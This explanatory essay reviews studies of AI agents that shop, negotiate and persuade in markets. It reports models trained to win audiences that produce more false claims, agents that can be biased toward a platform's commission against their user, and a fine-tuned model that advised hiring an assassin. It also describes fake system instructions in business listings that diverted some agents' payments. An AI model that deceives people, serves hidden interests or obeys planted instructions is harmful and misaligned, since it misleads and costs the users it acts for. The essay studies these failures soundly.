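A firm can now delegate a whole errand to a language model, such as finding a supplier, agreeing a price and paying. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, doubt that such an agent fits economists' usual model of a buyer or seller that pursues a fixed goal as well as it can. Developers train a language model first to predict text and then to give answers that human raters prefer or that fit a set of written principles, and whoever deploys it may add filters and hidden instructions. Nobody can say exactly what the resulting agent optimises. Training can also have odd side effects, as when a model that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code advised a user with marital problems to hire an assassin.

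An agent that misreads its user's wishes gets that user a worse deal. If many agents err independently and their errors average out, prices in a large market hardly change. But if they all lean the same way, for instance towards one marketplace, prices no longer reflect what people want. (Hadfield and Koh also cite a model in which such errors lower prices enough to leave consumers better off.)

Software agents also have options that people lack. If two programs can read each other's code, each can be written to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma only if the other's code is identical to its own. Neither principal then gains by switching to a program that defects, because the other program would defect too.

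### Ordering dinner in a simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market to see how well such agents shop. Some agents acted for customers who wanted Mexican food or a contractor, and others acted for the businesses. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, the larger one 100 and 300. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking, and an order that lacked any of these was worthless. The customer's utility was

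(value if the order met every requirement, otherwise 0) − price,

where the value was twice the average price of the items. Suppose a meal costs 18 dollars on average, so that its value is 36. A suitable meal at 14 dollars gives the customer 22, while a meal at 12 dollars without the necessary parking gives −12.

Finding the right business was much of the difficulty. When agents had to write their own search queries, those using commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than both choosing at random among businesses with the right items and choosing the cheapest of these without checking the extras. When the market instead gave each agent the three best matches, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility.

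In the larger restaurant market, showing the agents 100 search results instead of 3 lowered customers' total utility by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they saw.

Agents also rarely waited to compare offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and seldom the third. Suppose suitable meals at 14, 18 and 22 dollars are offered in random order. An agent that takes the first offer pays 18 dollars on average, 4 more than if it had waited for the cheapest. A restaurant can win this agent's order by replying faster, but not by cutting its price. These mistakes would not average out across the market, because every model that Bansal and colleagues tested erred in the same direction.

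Some businesses used deceptive descriptions, with tricks ranging from invented awards to fake system instructions to choose a particular business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to the agents' mistakes, since the agents had the right instructions. The market's rules also affected how much customers lost from those mistakes. A marketplace could, for example, hold all proposals until a deadline, then show them together. The businesses did not learn from past sales, so the experiment does not show how far they would go in competing on speed or inventing new tricks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may shop better.

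### Unequal bargainers and a generous shopkeeper

When agents negotiate for people, the other side's agent may be better at it. Anthropic tested this on its own staff in *Project Deal*. Claude interviewed each participant about what to sell, what price to ask and how to negotiate. The agents then made offers and closed deals without consulting them, and people met only to swap the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. By Anthropic's figures, reported in VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than 4,000 dollars.

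According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, Anthropic ran four versions of the market without telling participants, and only one determined who got what. In two versions, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50 per cent chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus agents closed about two more deals than Haiku agents, sold items for 2.68 dollars more and bought them for 2.45 dollars less. Each price gap was roughly 12 per cent of the average deal, which was worth about 22 dollars. Participants were broadly satisfied, and those with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

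Both kinds of agent traded as their principals had asked, but Haiku agents got worse terms because they were less capable. The price gap is a transfer from one trader to the other, so it does not change social welfare. If everyone paid for the stronger agent, nobody would keep the price advantage. The traders were colleagues exchanging cheap goods, so the gap could be quite different for a house or a supply contract.

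A principal might also try to gain by giving its agent a false objective, as in the meta-game between principals. Hadfield and Koh point out that people often do better by delegating a negotiation to someone less eager for a deal, and that an AI agent's preferences are in principle easy to choose. But both sides can do this. Suppose an item is worth 20 to the buyer and 10 to the seller. If the buyer tells its agent that the item is worth 14, and the seller tells its agent to refuse less than 16, the agents cannot agree and the principals lose a joint gain of 10.

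Counterparts sometimes discover that an agent gives way too easily. Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small office shop. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees talked the agent into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The agent had the right objective but did not stick to it when customers asked for bargains.

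In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including software for keeping customer records. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to the company's account in MarketNews' *Project Vend* (2026). The Decoder reports that people could still manipulate the agent and that it made legal errors. Anthropic changed the models and the set-up together, so we can't tell from the results which change helped more.

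### Training a model to win customers and votes

None of these experiments trained a model on the results of its own trades. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign messages for political candidates or social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who commented on two competing messages and chose one.

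Text feedback, the method that usually won most often, trained the model on the messages that the majority had chosen and also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The model was instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou then tested it on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task, and used GPT-4o to flag messages that misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False messages before training | False messages after training |
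|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

A principal that only wanted to win benefited from training, although the gain for Qwen's sales pitches was tiny. Llama's gain in sales carried over to human readers, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. But false messages became more common in five of the six cases. For example, one pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

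The evidence for sales is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3 per cent raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. The 14 per cent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches in a thousand, which could be noise, since three checks of the untrained model gave rates between 1.8 and 2.5 per cent. The corresponding increase in Qwen's social media posts is much larger and appeared in every check. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, sales misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose on average, but election disinformation did not.

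The problem here is an objective that rewards only winning, combined with rules that set no penalty for false claims. The audience saw only the two messages and could not check them. El and Zou suggest that real people, who have other sources of information, might punish fabrications. A rival that also trained its model would remove most of the advantage gained from training. When two Llama models trained by different methods competed for sales, the better one won only 50.5 per cent of the time, and training had made neither of them more honest.

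### Training in a world that does not react

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to developers training models on fixed text, adjusting them against a fixed reward model and testing them on fixed benchmarks. Once people, institutions and other algorithms react to a system, it performs differently than it did in tests, which the paper calls the *train-test-deploy gap*. The more heavily a system exploits a pattern in past data, the sooner those reactions destroy the pattern.

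In the paper's example, rival booking agents make phantom reservations to secure tables, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Every agent does its job, yet hundreds of people cannot dine while tables stand empty. Trivedi and colleagues do not think better forecasting would solve the problem, because a new system creates situations with no precedent and people also react to the forecasts. People also might not accept arrangements that a system imposed on them, however good its forecasts. They define cooperation as the process through which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, so a system trained to optimise alone is unlikely to contribute to it.

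The office shop fits this argument best. Customers found and exploited a weakness that training had not removed. But the shop later became profitable with newer models and better tools, so the gap could be narrowed. The simulated restaurants and audiences are weaker evidence, because agents lost money or deceived people there even though nobody was adapting to them.

In Project Deal, agents built on general-purpose models reached 186 agreements. This does not necessarily contradict the argument, because Trivedi and colleagues hold that competition leads to cooperation only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings with identifiable partners and ways to punish cheating. Coworkers who swap goods in person largely meet these conditions, while traders in an anonymous online market often do not.

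Two findings from other settings limit the argument. First, reactions can reinforce the pattern that a system exploits. In the coin example, forecasts of default help to cause default, so the data confirm them. Second, learning among counterparts that react does not guarantee a good outcome. The Q-learners that settled on high prices had learned against adapting rivals, and the resulting equilibrium harmed buyers.

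A direct test would train the same model twice, once against fixed counterparts and once against counterparts that learn, then compare how the two versions perform among new learners. None of the market experiments did this. Trivedi and colleagues call for evaluations in which the test data depend on the system being tested, as they do under a distribution map.

### Agents with several masters

An agent may also serve someone besides its user. The developer chooses its principles, the company that deploys it may add instructions that the user never sees, and a marketplace may want it to favour certain sellers. Suppose an agent ranks meals by the customer's utility plus the platform's commission. A meal that is worth 20 to the customer and pays a commission of 1 scores 21, while one that is worth 18 and pays a commission of 4 scores 22. The agent orders the second meal, and the customer gets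 2 less utility than the first would have given.

The customer cannot easily tell this from an honest mistake, and could not know how much to offer the agent to change its choice. The restaurant market simulation did not test for such conflicts, because its agents had instructions to serve only their own side.

### Competition among biased advisers

Users may be able to protect themselves by comparing several systems with different biases. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults medical models that each favour a sponsor's drug.

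Suppose half of the patients need drug A and half need drug B. The models can tell which, but the doctor cannot. The right drug is worth 0.6 to the doctor and the wrong one 0.4. Company A's model values treatments as the doctor does, plus 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes A. If it is the only adviser, it does best to recommend A for everyone. This gives it 0.8 on average, compared with 0.75 for honest advice, and leaves the doctor with 0.5, the same as without advice. (*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies the general case of a single misaligned adviser.)

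If company B adds a model with the same bias towards B, and each model recommends its own company's drug, the doctor still learns nothing. But the doctor could evaluate both models and then use only the more helpful one. While the doctor uses A's model, B's model gets 0.5. If B's model offered honest advice, the doctor would switch to it and it would get 0.75. Each model therefore gains by being slightly more honest than the other, until both are fully honest and the doctor gets 0.6.

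For this to work in general, some weighted average of the systems' objectives must be close to the user's. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a in situation y, and Uᵢ(a, y) that of system i. There must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

In the example, the average of the two models' utilities is always the doctor's utility plus 0.15, so ε is 0 even though each model is biased. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium among the providers, a user who picks the most helpful system gets a utility of at least V − 2ε, where V is the utility a perfectly aligned system would provide.

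To prove this, suppose the user got less. Any provider could then win the user by switching to a perfectly aligned system's policy. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so the switch does not raise the weighted average of providers' utilities. Apart from the constant, that average is within ε of the user's utility before and after the switch. The switch can therefore raise the user's utility by at most 2ε, which contradicts the assumption.

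Competition does not help if all the systems share a bias. If both companies sold drug A, neither model would gain by becoming honest. In that case ε would be 0.15, and the theorem would guarantee the doctor only 0.3, which is less than the doctor gets without advice.

The condition might also hold if all developers try to match the user's values and their errors are independent. But by the paper's formula, with ten actions, ten situations and ε = 0.1, it would take about 415 systems to be 95 per cent sure that the condition holds. There are far fewer major providers, and systems trained on similar data may well share errors.

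Collina and colleagues prove similar results for a user who consults every system before each decision. One result covers a user who reports their beliefs honestly and tends to choose the best action but doesn't always, as long as the user and the systems have enough knowledge in common. With two actions, this guarantee requires a conversation of about 6 × 10¹⁴ rounds to bring the user's estimates within 0.1 of the correct values 99 per cent of the time.

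Collina and colleagues tested the condition by having GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios. They used its ratings under one instruction to represent the user's values, and its ratings under 100 rewordings of that instruction to represent imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted average of these systems' ratings had about half the squared error of the best single system. In a similar test against real viewers' film ratings, the best weighted average reduced the error by 71 per cent, although a simple average did worse than the best single system. Weighted combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' survey answers better than any one model did.

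These tests measured average error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error. They also used a model's ratings as its objective, and those ratings may differ from what a provider trains its system to do.

Another simulation tested competition among up to six providers in small games, using payoff tables instead of language models. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees. Adding a second provider usually brought a significant gain.

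The theorem assumes that the user knows how each system behaves and can work out which one helps most. El and Zou's audience could judge messages only by their text, so competition rewarded persuasive messages whether or not they were true. The participants in Project Deal did not clearly notice when they had the weaker agent. Likewise, a doctor who never found out how patients fared would have no reason to choose the honest model.
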